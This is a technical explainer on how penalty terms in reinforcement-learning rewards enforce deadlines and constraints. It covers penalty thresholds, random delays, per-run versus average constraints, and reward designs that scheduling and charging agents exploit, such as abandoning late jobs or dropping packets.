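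The multiplier is too small because it measures the rate of gain only at the limit, and in this example the rate rises as the violation grows. Near the limit of 0.5, the objective improves by 0.58 per unit of excess, but the average from there to π/2 is 1.73 per unit. The same problem arises with a deadline when being slightly late gains almost nothing but being very late gains a lot. For instance, an agent that abandons the schedule might have time for a second, more valuable job.

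A sufficient κ guarantees only that x* is the best point, and an algorithm that moves in small steps may not reach it. With κ = 2 and ε = 0.5, the penalised objective has a local maximum at x ≈ 1.11. The algorithm ends at x* if it starts below this maximum and at π/2 if it starts above. Raising κ moves the maximum closer to π/2 but never removes it, because sin x levels off there and the penalty stops growing while cos x is still falling. Even at κ = 10, the algorithm moves away from x* if it starts above about 1.47.

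Allowing random choices restores the convexity that the theorem needs, but the agent can then meet the limit on average while breaking it in some runs. Suppose the agent picks x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 otherwise. The average of sin x is then 0.5, and the average of cos x is 0.50, better than the 0.87 at x*. A ReLU applied to the average, as in P3O, gives this mixture for any κ above 1. The mixture meets the limit on average, as the theorem guarantees, but breaks it in half of all runs. If the ReLU is applied to each run separately, the mixture incurs a penalty whenever the agent picks x = π/2, and the agent returns to x* once κ exceeds 1.73.

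Ramirez and colleagues argue against using fixed weights for non-negotiable requirements, partly because tuning the weights takes many training runs. They exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise the violation and not the constrained quantity itself. A ReLU penalty on tardiness is one of these methods, so their proof that no weight works doesn't apply to it. Their example still shows that the ReLU penalty's factor cannot be determined from the multiplier.

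### Penalties for failure in deterministic systems

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) reach a stronger conclusion without assuming concavity or convexity. They study deterministic systems in which the agent receives a fixed penalty F if it enters a failure state. They ask when the best policy under this penalty is also the best among the policies that never fail.

The answer depends on the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which some policy avoids failure forever. A state can be outside the kernel before any failure has happened. For example, if a job needs eight more hours of work and the deadline is six hours away, the job isn't late yet, but it will miss the deadline whatever the agent does. If the job needs only five hours, the state is inside the kernel and stays there as long as the agent doesn't waste more than an hour.

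Massiani and colleagues prove that when F exceeds a finite threshold F*, all optimal policies that start inside the kernel stay there. These policies also achieve the highest return possible for any safe policy. Raising F further doesn't affect them, because they never incur the penalty. The proof assumes an upper bound on how long the system can last after leaving the kernel. Every run that leaves therefore incurs the penalty within a known time, so a large enough F makes leaving worse than staying.

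That known time matters because the penalty is discounted. If failure comes n steps after the agent leaves the kernel, the penalty is scaled by γⁿ as of the step when the agent leaves. With γ = 0.99 and n = 200, this factor is 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, so the penalty has to be about 7.5 times as large as it would be without the delay. With γ = 0.9, it would have to be more than a billion times as large.

The paper gives a sufficient threshold for systems that move in steps:

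F* = [ r_out·(1 − γⁿ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (r_leave − r_stay)/γ − V_min ] / γⁿ.

Here n is the longest possible time to failure, and r_out is the highest reward per step outside the kernel. The reward r_leave is the highest for any action that does not lead into the kernel, and r_stay is the lowest for any action that does. V_min is the lowest return that the best safe policy earns from any state in the kernel. The bracketed expression is an upper bound on what the agent could gain by leaving, and dividing by γⁿ offsets the penalty's discounting.

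If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, taking the worst case for every term gives F* ≈ 655 when failure can be 200 steps away and F* ≈ 24.5 when it is at most 20 steps away. These are safe upper estimates, so a smaller penalty may be enough in a particular system.

In one of the paper's examples, a robot on a shelf has a deliberately bad reward. It loses 1 per unit of time on the shelf, except at the far end, and gains 1 per unit of time while falling off. It receives the penalty only when it hits the floor and breaks. With the settings used for the paper's plots, the formula gives a threshold of 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time, 39 if it takes three and 295 if it takes five.

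Discounting less lowers the threshold only up to a point. For a fall of one unit, the threshold is 27 when γ is 0.02 per unit of time, 4.2 when it is 0.51, and 5.4 when it is 0.90. A robot that discounts less gives more weight to the penalty, but also to the negative rewards from the long journey along the shelf.

A second example shows how much the required penalty depends on the rest of the reward. A simulated satellite fails if it comes too close to the planet or drifts out of radio range. When the only reward is for reaching the correct orbit and staying there, any positive penalty keeps it safe. When Massiani and colleagues rewarded it for being near the right distance, whatever its speed, the penalty had to rise to 111, because a satellite moving too fast to be saved could still collect this reward on its way past. When they instead subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use,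 the penalty had to be at least 136, because staying safe now lowered the satellite's reward. A scheduling agent that earns reward for partial progress on a job it can no longer finish on time has the same incentive as the satellite rewarded for distance.

They also conclude that if one doomed state leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one. For a deadline, this means penalising the agent as soon as the remaining work exceeds the time left before D. To do this, the designer has to know how long the work takes, which is easy in a workshop with fixed job lengths and much harder elsewhere.

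This theorem uses a fixed penalty for entering a failure state, but the result extends to some ReLU penalties. If time moves in discrete steps, a late job is at least one step late. A penalty of κ for each late step, applied when that step occurs, is therefore at least as large as a single fixed penalty of κ, so any κ above F* is enough. Because a late job can often still earn reward after its deadline, F* must be larger than in the formula above, which assumes that the run ends at failure. Massiani and colleagues note that discounting keeps this extra reward bounded, so the threshold remains finite. The penalty per hour may still need to be very large. If steps are one second long, it must exceed 3,600 times F* per hour of tardiness for this argument to hold.

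Discounting also breaks the equivalence between a penalty of κ at every late step and a single penalty of κ·(T − D) when the job finishes. With γ = 0.99 and penalties discounted back to the deadline, a job that is 100 steps late incurs 63κ under the first scheme and 37κ under the second. At 500 steps late, the figures are 98κ and 3.3κ. Under the second scheme, the discounted penalty peaks at a delay of about 100 steps and then declines, so an agent that is already later than that can reduce it by delaying further, and an agent that never finishes receives no penalty.

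All of this holds for a limit of zero risk. If the designer tolerates a small risk of failure, a fixed penalty per failure may no longer work. Massiani and colleagues give an example where the agent is allowed to take a high-reward but fatal action with a probability of up to 10 per cent. The agent always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability is equally good, including those that break the limit. A ReLU penalty on the amount by which the policy's overall risk exceeds the limit would lead the agent to choose 10 per cent, but the designer would have to apply it to the expected risk, as P3O does, rather than to the outcome of each run.

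The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the true optimum. A neural network estimates the values of many states with the same weights, so a very large penalty outside the kernel can distort its estimates inside it. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty is enough in that case. They expect their result to hold for systems with random disturbances if some policy avoids failure under every disturbance. If no such policy exists, every policy will sometimes incur the penalty, and they expect penalising failure to make the policy worse at its task.

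## What does the penalty enforce when completion times are random?

When completion times are random, a designer can apply the ReLU to each run or to the average over runs. The two formulas look almost the same, but they train the agent to meet different limits.

### Penalising each run or penalising the average

The usual reward penalty applies the ReLU to each run. Averaged over all runs, it costs the agent

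κ·E[max(0, T − D)].

P3O, the algorithm from Zhang and colleagues, takes the average first. With elapsed time as the cost and D as the threshold, it subtracts

κ·max(0, E[T] − D).

In the earlier batch where half the jobs finish 4 minutes early and half 4 minutes late, the usual penalty averages 2κ. The average completion time is D, so P3O's penalty is zero for any κ.

The two versions also train the agent differently. If the average completion time is over the limit, P3O rewards the agent for saving time in any run, including runs that were already early, because an hour saved in any run lowers the average by the same amount.

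Zhang and colleagues limit expected cost, though they describe meeting this limit as "hard constraint satisfaction". In one of their tests, an agent gathers apples and has to avoid bombs, with an expected cost of at most 0.5 per episode. If each bomb costs 1, an agent that hits one bomb every second episode satisfies this constraint.

The difference disappears if the designer uses tardiness as the cost and zero as the threshold, because P3O's ReLU then leaves the average unchanged. With a threshold of β hours, P3O penalises only the average tardiness above β, so the designer can choose the tolerance directly. A per-run penalty also results in some average tardiness, but the designer cannot tell from κ what that average will be.

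### When one job in ten runs over

In the ten-hour job, worth 20·ln(1 + t) after t hours of work, any κ above 1.82 made the agent stop at the deadline. In a variant of that example, one job in ten takes five hours longer than planned, the extra time adds nothing to the result, and the agent must choose t in advance. To be certain of finishing on time, the agent can plan at most five hours of work. This variant and those below are invented, like the original example.

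Each planned hour between the fifth and the tenth adds an hour of tardiness to one job in ten, so it raises the average penalty by 0.1κ. Each planned hour after the tenth raises it by κ.

| κ | Planned hours | Jobs late | Average tardiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10% | 30 min |
| 18 | 10 | 10% | 30 min |
| 25 | 7 | 10% | 12 min |
| 34 | 5 | None | 0 |

When κ is between 1.82 and 18.2, raising it doesn't change the plan, and a tenth of the jobs finish five hours late. Between 18.2 and 33.3, the agent plans less work, which makes the delays shorter but not less frequent. From 33.3 upwards, no job is late, but the value of the work has fallen from 48.0 to 35.8.

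The threshold of 33.3 is the hourly gain after five hours of work (3.33) divided by the probability of a delay (0.1). The agent weights the penalty by the probability of incurring it, so rarer delays require a larger penalty. If only one job in a thousand ran over, κ would have to be 3,333 to prevent lateness.

With a flat penalty F, by contrast, the agent works all 30 hours and is always late if F is up to about 23. If F is between 23 and 121, it plans ten hours of work and is late one time in ten. If F is above 121, it plans five hours.

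### Which constraint does each penalty solve?

Jiang and colleagues prove general versions of these results. They add the cost accumulated so far to the agent's state, so the reward function can detect the step at which a run exceeds its limit and apply the penalty there. They also divide the penalty at step t by γᵗ to cancel the discounting, so that lateness counts equally whenever it occurs. With γ = 0.99, the penalty at step 500 is about 152 times its nominal size.

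For a per-run ReLU penalty, they show that any optimal policy also solves a problem with an expected-excess constraint (their "Conditional Value at Risk"), meaning it earns the most reward of all policies whose average tardiness is at most some level β. The proof sets β to the average tardiness of the optimal policy itself. If another policy earned more reward with no more tardiness, its penalised return would be higher, so the first policy would not have been optimal. In the example with κ = 25, seven hours is the best plan with an average tardiness of at most 12 minutes.

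The theorem also limits how large β can be:

β ≤ (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/κ.

Here Ψ* is the highest expected reward without a deadline, and Ψ̄ is the highest expected reward of a policy that is never late. A policy that is never late incurs no penalty, so the optimal policy must have an expected reward of at least Ψ̄ after its penalty is subtracted. The optimal policy's expected reward before the penalty is at most Ψ*, so its average penalty, κβ, is at most Ψ* − Ψ̄.

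In the example, the agent earns 68.7 with no deadline and 35.8 if it is never late, a difference of 32.8. With κ = 25, the bound on average tardiness is 1.3 hours, while the actual average is 0.2 hours. With κ = 40, the bound is 0.8 hours, although no job is late. The bound is loose and stays above zero for every finite κ, so we cannot use it to show that a particular penalty enforces a hard limit.

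The same argument works for a flat penalty, with the probability of lateness in place of average tardiness. A policy that is optimal under a flat penalty is also optimal under a chance constraint, which caps the probability of lateness at some level α, and α shrinks as the penalty grows. If the penalty is infinite, the optimal policy is the best one that is never late, so the penalty enforces the worst-case constraint.

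In all of these results, the penalty determines the level, which the designer learns only afterwards. Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, a later version of the same work, acknowledge that the theorems only show that a matching level exists. Some levels have no matching penalty, as in the example from Massiani and colleagues with a 10 per cent risk limit. If the designer of the ten-hour job wants at most 5 per cent of jobs to be late, the best solution is to plan five hours half the time and ten hours the other half, which earns 41.9 on average. With a flat charge, this mixture is optimal only at the tipping point of about 121, where it ties with many others.

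Jiang and colleagues also offer a penalty that guarantees a chosen level, though not that the policy is the best one at that level. Once a run exceeds its limit, this penalty applies to the whole cost and not only to the excess. For a deadline, a late job loses κT and a punctual one loses nothing, so the penalty jumps by κD at the deadline and then rises at κ per hour. The probability of lateness is at most α if

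κ ≥ (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/(αD),

because every late run loses at least κD. For a 5 per cent limit in the example, this gives κ ≥ 65.7. The agent in fact stops being late at about 8.1, so a designer who used the formula would set the penalty eight times higher than necessary.

### Delays with no upper limit

These bounds use Ψ̄, so they require a policy that is never late. This assumption is explicit in the proof for the infinite penalty. Many real delays have no known maximum, in which case such a policy may not exist.

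Suppose every job exceeds its planned time by a random delay, exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 hour. Long delays are rare, but a delay of any length is possible. If the agent plans for a job to take t hours, where t is at most 10, the probability of missing the 10-hour deadline is e^−(10−t).

One more planned hour makes the job an hour later in every run that is already late, and changes nothing in runs that are well within the deadline. The average penalty therefore rises at a rate of κ·P(late) per planned hour. The agent adds work until this equals the gain, so at the best plan

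P(late) = (gain per extra hour of work)/κ.

| κ | Planned hours | Jobs late | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.91 | 92% | 47.8 |
| 10 | 8.45 | 21% | 44.9 |
| 100 | 6.39 | 2.7% | 40.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.40 | 0.37% | 33.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.53 | 0.057% | 25.2 |

With κ = 2, which exactly enforced the deadline when there were no delays, 92 per cent of jobs are now late, by an hour on average. After the second row, each tenfold increase in κ cuts the share of late jobs roughly sevenfold but leaves more work unfinished. At κ ≈ 440,000 the agent does no work, and about one job in 22,000 is still late.

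The same argument bounds average tardiness when any other policy replaces the never-late one. If that policy earns reward R₀ and has average tardiness β₀, the bound becomes β ≤ β₀ + (Ψ* − R₀)/κ. Raising κ therefore pushes average tardiness towards the lowest level that any policy can achieve, which is above zero in this example.

If every available policy is sometimes late, no training method can produce one that is always on time, whatever penalty it uses. The designer would have to change the task, for example by letting the agent submit a partial result at the deadline even if the rest is unfinished.

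Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, avoid the problem by asking for less. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of reaching an unsafe state as low as possible, even if that is not zero. They study undiscounted tasks in which a run ends when the agent reaches an unsafe state, and they look for a flat penalty that makes every optimal policy safe in this sense. Their answer, the "Minmax penalty", has the size

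(range of rewards per step) × (longest expected run) / (controllability).

The first two terms together bound the reward an agent could gain by taking a risk. *Controllability* measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. It is 1 in their deterministic tasks and 0 when the agent's choices make no difference. The flat charge of 121 in the ten-hour job follows the same logic. Planning ten hours instead of five gains the agent 12.1 and raises its risk by 0.1, and 12.1 divided by 0.1 is 121.

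In the paper's four-state example, controllability is |1 − 2p|, where p sets the randomness of the moves. This term multiplies the required penalty by 5 at p = 0.4 and by 50 at p = 0.49. At p = 0.5 the agent has no influence, and the formula gives no finite penalty. The definition of controllability uses the smallest difference in risk between any two policies. That difference is zero whenever two policies are equally safe, so the formula only makes sense if the definition excludes such pairs.

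### When is a finite factor enough?

If the task has finitely many states, actions and time steps, and some policy is never late, a finite κ is always enough. Such a task has finitely many deterministic policies (those that make no random choices), so the ones that are ever late all have an average tardiness of at least some δ > 0. A late deterministic policy therefore scores at most Ψ* − κδ, which is below Ψ̄ once κ exceeds (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/δ. Policies that choose at random are mixtures of deterministic ones, so including a late policy in the mixture can only lower the score.

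This κ can be very large, because δ is small when lateness is rare or brief. Suppose the agent in the one-in-ten example can only plan whole hours. The least tardy of its late plans is six hours, with an average tardiness of 0.1 hours, so the formula gives κ ≈ 328, although the smallest factor that works is 30.8.

Without the requirement of finitely many choices, there may be no κ large enough to keep the agent always on time. Suppose the delay is equally likely to be any length from 0 to 5 hours. It now has a firm maximum, so the agent can guarantee being on time by planning five hours. If it plans slightly longer, it is late only when the delay is close to its maximum, and then only by a little. At five hours, the average penalty's rate of increase is therefore zero, while the value of the work rises by 3.33 per hour. The agent therefore plans a little more than five hours, however large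 κ is. It is late 3.2 per cent of the time at κ = 100 and 0.33 per cent of the time at κ = 1,000.

Averaging over a continuous range of delays smooths out the kink that made the ReLU penalty exact. The penalty for each run still has a kink at the deadline, but the average penalty behaves like a quadratic one near the point where it starts to rise from zero. The earlier example kept its kink because the delay, which occurred one time in ten, was always exactly five hours.

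If the clock counts whole minutes, the number of choices is finite again, and a κ of about 1,000 is sufficient. If the clock counts seconds, κ must be about 60,000. A designer who relied on the finite-state result would therefore need a penalty that depends on the clock's precision, even though the job and its delays are the same.

### Seeing the clock

So far the agent has had to choose its plan in advance. Suppose instead that any five-hour delay comes before the work begins, and that the agent can see how much time has passed. If there is no delay, it works for ten hours. If there is a delay, it has five hours left and stops at the deadline as long as κ is above 3.33.

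The agent that sees the clock therefore needs a κ only a tenth of the 33.3 needed without it. Once the delay has happened, further work is certain to make the job late, so the agent no longer discounts the penalty by the one-in-ten chance of a delay. This agent also gets more done, earning 46.8 on average without ever being late, while the agent without a clock has to plan five hours every time and earns 35.8.

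*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022) reports a similar effect in simulation. Its agents had a *safety budget*, a limit on the total cost in each run, and could observe how much of it remained. Without this information, an agent balancing a double pendulum left part of its budget unused and did worse at the task. On a single pendulum, removing the information made little difference, because the test runs all started from nearly the same position and had therefore used about the same amount of budget at any given time. A designer who tested only the simpler task might conclude that the agent didn't need the information.

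### An unlimited penalty and a bounded one

Sootla and colleagues wanted a limit that holds with probability 1, so they gave every step after the budget runs out an infinite cost. For a deadline, the budget is D and each hour uses one unit, so the remaining budget is the time left. They prove that if an optimal policy with a finite expected cost exists, it almost surely stays within the budget and is the best policy that does.

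No algorithm can train on infinite costs, so in practice the researchers replace infinity with a finite number n. For a deadline, this amounts to a ReLU penalty that the agent incurs at each late step. Here n plays the role of κ, but it replaces the step's ordinary cost instead of adding to it. As n grows, the best achievable score converges to that of the infinite-cost problem. The guarantee applies only to the infinite-cost problem, and the researchers caution that in some settings a policy trained with a large n may not approximate it well.

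Their experiments compared this method with two that constrain the average cost. On the double pendulum, those two met their limit on average by keeping costs low from some starting positions and exceeding the limit from others, even though the system itself was deterministic. The Sauté agents mostly kept each run within the limit. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs, but such runs became more common again at 10,000 and 100,000, values far above the task's ordinary costs of 0 to 1 per step. The researchers attribute the reversal to numerical problems in training.

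They describe the policies for the single pendulum as safe with probability 1 because no test run exceeded the budget. They trained each method five times and tested each policy on 100 runs. Even if all 500 runs were independent, zero failures would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.6 per cent. In a harder navigation task, a few runs exceeded the budget.

Jiang and colleagues object that an unlimited penalty is too conservative. In their example, the limit is 4, and an agent can take either of two routes that earn 8 at a cost of 5, or a third that earns 3 at a cost of 3. Under the unlimited penalty, the agent always takes the third route and earns 3. Their own method earns 4 on average, but they required its agent to take every route at least a tenth of the time, so a fifth of its runs break the limit. All of the additional reward comes from those runs. This is an improvement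 if the limit applies to the average cost, but if it is a hard limit on every run, no policy that meets it can earn more than 3.

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, instead limit how steep the penalty can get. They study tasks that continue indefinitely, such as controlling a wireless transmitter that has to keep its average delay below a limit. Like Sootla and colleagues, they add the accumulated excess to the state, but their penalty is a *Huber function*, a ReLU with a rounded corner. It is zero while the total is within the limit, then rises quadratically at first and linearly after that.

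The slope of the straight part is 2/m, where m is an average margin per step by which some policy is known to stay inside the limit. The Lagrange multiplier in this setting is at most 1/m, so the slope is at least twice the multiplier, which is more than exact-penalty theory requires. At each step, the agent loses only the latest increase in the penalty, and it recovers some of the penalty if it reduces the excess. These changes add up to the penalty on the final total. Because the slope has a maximum, no single step can produce an extreme reward, and the analysis of how fast the agent learns depends on this bound.

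In return, Yu and colleagues get a guarantee that covers the learning period as well as the final policy. With high probability, the total excess after N steps grows no faster than about √N, so the average excess per step shrinks towards zero even if the total keeps growing. Time saved in some steps also offsets time lost in others. The penalty's corner is rounded so widely that it reaches its full slope only when the accumulated excess passes √N, which is about 179 units for the 32,000 steps of their simulation. This guarantee is acceptable for a transmitter with a limit on average delay, but a controller could miss a hard deadline many times and still satisfy it.

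## How do agents trade lateness against the rest of the reward?

Under a ReLU penalty, a large enough gain elsewhere in the reward can outweigh the penalty for a missed deadline. Sometimes the agent is late because κ is too low, and raising κ prevents the lateness. In other cases, the formula leaves out part of the harm. For example, a job that never finishes has no completion time, so the reward may include no tardiness penalty for it. Raising κ does not fix this error and can make the agent's behaviour worse.

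### When being late saves more than it costs

In the ten-hour job, the agent worked past the deadline whenever an extra hour earned more than κ. An agent can also gain from lateness by avoiding a cost, which may change from day to day.

Suppose a charging station must deliver 10 kilowatt-hours to a car by 10 pm, which takes one hour. Electricity costs 40 cents per kilowatt-hour before 10 pm and 15 cents afterwards, so charging the car an hour late saves 2.50. The agent is late if the penalty κ is 2 per hour and on time if κ is 3. But on a windy night the later price might fall to 5 cents, which raises the saving to 3.50, and then the agent with κ = 3 is late too. To prevent this, κ must exceed the largest possible saving, which the designer may not know.

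*Emission-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Electric Vehicle Charging and Carbon Dioxide Reduction* (2026) deals with a similar conflict. Its reward penalises carbon emissions, and the easiest way to cut emissions is not to charge the cars. The researchers therefore gave unmet demand the same large weight as the penalty for draining the cars' batteries back into the grid. They argue that this stops the agent from cutting emissions at the drivers' expense. But matching those two weights is not enough by itself, because the agent charges a car only if the gain in driver satisfaction outweighs the emissions penalty, which depends on its own weight and on how the grid is generating power at that hour.

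A bonus for punctuality also changes how much the agent loses by being late. *SLA-Aware Task Offloading in the IoT Edge-Cloud Continuum* (Golla, Korine Palli and Bandaru, 2026) simulates systems that process small computing tasks from sensors and other devices. The agent sends each task either to a nearby "edge" server, which is fast but may have a queue, or to a distant cloud. In the smallest system, the limit is 50 milliseconds for critical tasks and 90 for analytics tasks. The operator considers a missed critical task five times as harmful as a missed analytics task, so their weights are 10 and 2. One version of the reward subtracts the task's weight for each miss and adds 1 for each task that meets its limit.

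A miss then reduces the agent's reward by the penalty plus the bonus it would otherwise have earned, or 11 for a critical task and 3 for an analytics task. The ratio between the two falls from 5 to about 3.7. Suppose the agent can save one critical task only by missing four analytics tasks. The operator would want it to do so, because the penalty for the critical task is 10 and the four analytics penalties total 8. The agent misses the critical task instead, since that reduces its reward by 11 rather than 12.

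To correct this, the designer adds the bonus to each penalty and chooses the penalties so that the two sums have the operator's ratio. If the average penalty stays at 6, the corrected penalties are about 10.67 and 1.33. Multiplying both original penalties by 100 would also nearly remove the distortion, since a bonus of 1 would then be tiny compared with either penalty.

These systems are small enough for Golla and colleagues to compute the best policy exactly, so they can separate faults in the reward from faults in learning. A perfect learner comes within 0.13 per cent of the lowest possible cost to the operator with the corrected penalties, but ends up 65 to 118 per cent above it with one penalty for all classes. Raising that common penalty would not help, because the agent would still try to minimise the total number of misses. Analytics tasks are easier to serve on time. In the smallest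 system, they meet their limit with up to four tasks ahead of them in the queue, while a critical task can have at most one.

Setting a separate penalty for each class did not make the trained agents optimal. Golla and colleagues trained them with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common learning algorithm. The agents' costs were 9 to 11 per cent above the optimum in the smallest system and 41 to 76 per cent above it in the larger ones. Training ten times longer did not close the gap.

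### Jobs that are already late

Under a flat charge, the agent loses nothing more by delaying a job that is already late. Suppose that at noon a workshop has one job that was due at 11 am and needs another hour, and three one-hour jobs due at 5 pm. The machine can finish all four by 4 pm in any order. With a flat charge and no discounting, every order scores the same, so the late customer may have to wait until 4 pm even though the other jobs could wait. With a ReLU penalty, the agent does the late job first, because leaving it until last would add 3κ to the penalty. Raising the flat charge would make no difference, because the late job has already incurred it.

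*TempoNet*, the scheduler for real-time computing tasks, uses a reward of this kind. The agent gains 1 for each job it completes and loses 1 for each missed deadline, so a job that finishes late is worth zero, however late it is. The researchers compared this reward with several others on an industrial workload of 600 tasks and eight processor cores:

| Reward | Deadlines met | 95th-percentile lateness |
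|---|---|---|
| Flat penalty | 89.2% | 18.3 ms |
| Penalty that grows with lateness | 89.1% | 13.1 ms |
| Bonus for finishing early | 89.5% | 15.0 ms |
| ReLU penalty on negative slack | 90.4% | 11.7 ms |

The lateness penalty hardly changed the share of deadlines met, but reduced 95th-percentile lateness by more than a quarter. This is consistent with the flat penalty giving the agent little reason to hurry jobs that were already late.

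Slack is the time left before the deadline minus the work remaining, so it turns negative as soon as a job can no longer finish on time. A ReLU penalty on negative slack therefore starts before the deadline, which may be why it did best on both measures. However, the published formula uses a rounded version of slack that elsewhere in the paper has a minimum of zero. Under that formula the penalty would never apply, so the experiment presumably used the original values. The comparison has no error margins, and the captions of two other figures include instructions to replace their data with real measurements, so small differences in these results may not be meaningful.

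None of these rewards came close to enforcing the deadlines. In other tests, TempoNet met 79 per cent of deadlines on a processor with three tasks, compared with 11.67 per cent for the earliest-deadline-first rule. The processor was overloaded, so no scheduler could have met every deadline. In an industrial workload, TempoNet met 89.15 per cent of the deadlines for mission-critical tasks.

TempoNet met an average of 85 per cent of deadlines on 200 sets of five tasks, but this result is less impressive because the sets never needed more than the processor's full capacity. According to the paper, earliest-deadline-first is optimal under that condition if the tasks are independent and the processor can interrupt them. If the test satisfied those assumptions, and each job had until its task's next release to finish, this simple rule would have met every deadline.

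A designer can keep the fixed penalty and add one that grows with the violation. *Forecasting what Matters* (2026) does this for electric cars with unknown departure times. A car that leaves before it is full incurs a fixed penalty plus one proportional to the square of the missing energy. The squared term gives the agent a reason to keep charging a car that will not be full in time. The agent can still choose to leave a car partly charged if electricity is expensive enough.

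A growing penalty has the same weakness as a flat one if the designer caps it. *A Semantic-Aware Reinforcement Learning Scheduler for Parameterized Deep Learning Jobs* (Zhou, 2026) trains an agent to assign jobs to graphics processors. A job that finishes on time earns 5, while a late one incurs a penalty that depends on the delay as a fraction of the deadline. For a deadline at hour 10, the penalty is 0.2 for a job one hour late, 3 for five hours and 9 for ten hours. It stops growing at 12, when the job is about 13 hours and 20 minutes late.

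Zhou caps the penalty because very large penalties can destabilise training. Once a job's penalty reaches the cap, the agent has no reason to finish it sooner, and discounting makes waiting longer more rewarding. Even with the cap, the scheduler reduced the rate of missed deadlines by 29.6 per cent compared with strong alternatives. Letting the penalty rise gently beyond that level would restore some incentive to finish, but the penalty would again have no maximum.

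If late work is worthless, the scheduler can drop it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Online Scheduling Policy* (2024), Blanco, Russo and colleagues remove from the queue any job that has not started by its deadline. This leaves more processor time for jobs that can still be on time. Dropping late jobs suits an online service whose users have stopped waiting, but not a factory whose customer still needs the order.

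### One long delay or many short ones

A ReLU penalty adds up tardiness regardless of how it is spread across jobs. One job that is 100 minutes late incurs a penalty of 100κ, the same total as a hundred jobs that are each one minute late. When there is too much work, the agent can lower the total by repeatedly delaying the same job.

In an invented example, a machine receives a one-minute job every minute, each due one minute after it arrives. A ten-minute job that was due at minute 10 is also waiting. The machine cannot interrupt a job, so running the long one makes every later short job ten minutes late.

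If the stream contains N short jobs and the agent runs k of them before the long one, total tardiness is

k + 10(N − k).

The total falls by 9 each time the agent postpones the long job by another minute. The best policy is therefore to run all the short jobs first, so the long one waits 100 minutes if N is 100 and 1,000 minutes if N is 1,000. Raising κ multiplies every term by the same factor, so the best order doesn't change.

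With a quadratic penalty, the agent instead minimises

k² + 100(N − k).

The minimum is at k = 50, so the long job starts after 50 minutes, no matter how many short jobs are still to come. But every short job after that point is ten minutes late, and the other disadvantages of quadratic penalties described earlier still apply.

TempoNet's flat penalty had a related problem during bursts of work. In one test, the scheduler faced an average load of 125 per cent of capacity, plus ten short tasks every 20 milliseconds, each due within 10 milliseconds. It concentrated on the most urgent tasks and missed more deadlines among those with longer to run. It met 71.3 per cent of deadlines overall, about 18 percentage points less than under normal load.

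This bias seems to depend on overload. When the same researchers tested TempoNet at or below full capacity, it met 86.8 per cent of deadlines in the quarter of tasks with the shortest deadlines and 85.9 per cent in the quarter with the longest. With enough capacity, there is less need to miss one group's deadlines to meet another's.

To fix this, the researchers gave tasks with plenty of slack a small advantage in the scheduler's calculations and had the scheduler compute less during bursts. The two changes raised the share of deadlines met to 76.8 per cent without retraining. It is unclear how much the first change helped, because the researchers report only the combined result. A fixed advantage also doesn't limit how long a particular task might wait.

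The way a designer measures violations can also favour some customers. The emission-aware charging study measures satisfaction as the fraction of a car's demand that the station meets by departure. One kilowatt-hour raises this fraction by 0.1 for a car that needs 10 kWh and by 0.02 for a car that needs 50 kWh. If the penalty is proportional to the unmet fraction, an agent without enough power for every car gains more by serving the cars that need least. Measuring the shortfall in kilowatt-hours would remove this bias, but the agent would then have no reason to spread a shortage evenly across cars.

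To protect each customer, a designer can give every job its own limit or its own κ. Separate κ values help when the designer knows which jobs matter most, as in Golla and colleagues' system, but they do not prevent one job from waiting indefinitely behind others of the same class.

### Work that never finishes

As noted earlier, an agent that incurs its tardiness penalty only on completion can avoid it by never finishing the job.

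Suppose a job has reached its deadline with three hours of work left, and finishing it earns 5. With a penalty of κ = 1 per hour late, finishing is worth 5 − 3 = 2, so the agent finishes the job. Raising κ to 2 makes finishing worth 5 − 6 = −1, so the agent earns more by abandoning the job for a reward of zero.

Zhou's scheduler applies its deadline penalty only when a job is completed, so the agent could avoid the penalty by leaving late jobs unfinished at the end of a run. Zhou added a reward of 0.05 for every scheduling action to keep the agent active, but this is much smaller than the penalty for a job that is several hours late, so it would not be enough to make the agent finish such a job.

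*Performance Evaluation of 5G Delay-Sensitive Single-Carrier Multi-User Downlink Scheduling*, by Omer, Malandra and colleagues, has a clearer example of missed work improving the score. A simulated base station sends data packets to two devices, serving one device each millisecond. Up to ten packets can wait for each device, and the base station drops any that arrive when the queue is full. The researchers compared five reward or cost functions, four of which measure delay from the number of packets in the queues. A dropped packet is not in a queue, so it adds nothing to the measured delay.

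The four queue-based functions, which had no separate penalty for dropped packets, reduced delay but caused more packets to be dropped. When both devices had similar connections and equally heavy traffic, delay was about 8 per cent lower than under the fifth function, but the base station dropped about 60 per cent more packets. With unequal connections and traffic, delay was only 1.35 to 2.24 per cent lower, and the base station dropped 124 to 201 per cent more packets. The researchers had computed the optimal policy for each function, so better training would not have fixed the problem.

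Increasing the weight on delay would encourage the agent to drop more packets, because each drop would then avoid a larger delay penalty. Omer and colleagues instead added a penalty for each dropped packet and varied it from 0 to 100. With the queue-based reward functions, higher drop penalties reduced packet drops but increased delay, so the designer had to balance the two.

The effect of a given penalty also depended on the form of the delay cost. One function based the delay cost on the change in queue length at each step, not the length itself. With a discount factor of 0.98, the discounted sum of these changes over a run is only one-fiftieth of the usual delay cost. A penalty of 20 per dropped packet therefore had about the same relative weight as a penalty of 1,000 with the usual delay cost.

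The fifth function rewarded the base station for each packet it sent. Dropped packets earned nothing, so the function discouraged drops without a separate penalty. Adding a drop penalty reduced the drop rate by less than 5 per cent in the tests with similar connections and increased delay by 4 to 8 per cent. Rewarding sent packets corrected most of the measurement error, but it gives the agent no direct reason to prioritise the packet that has waited longest.

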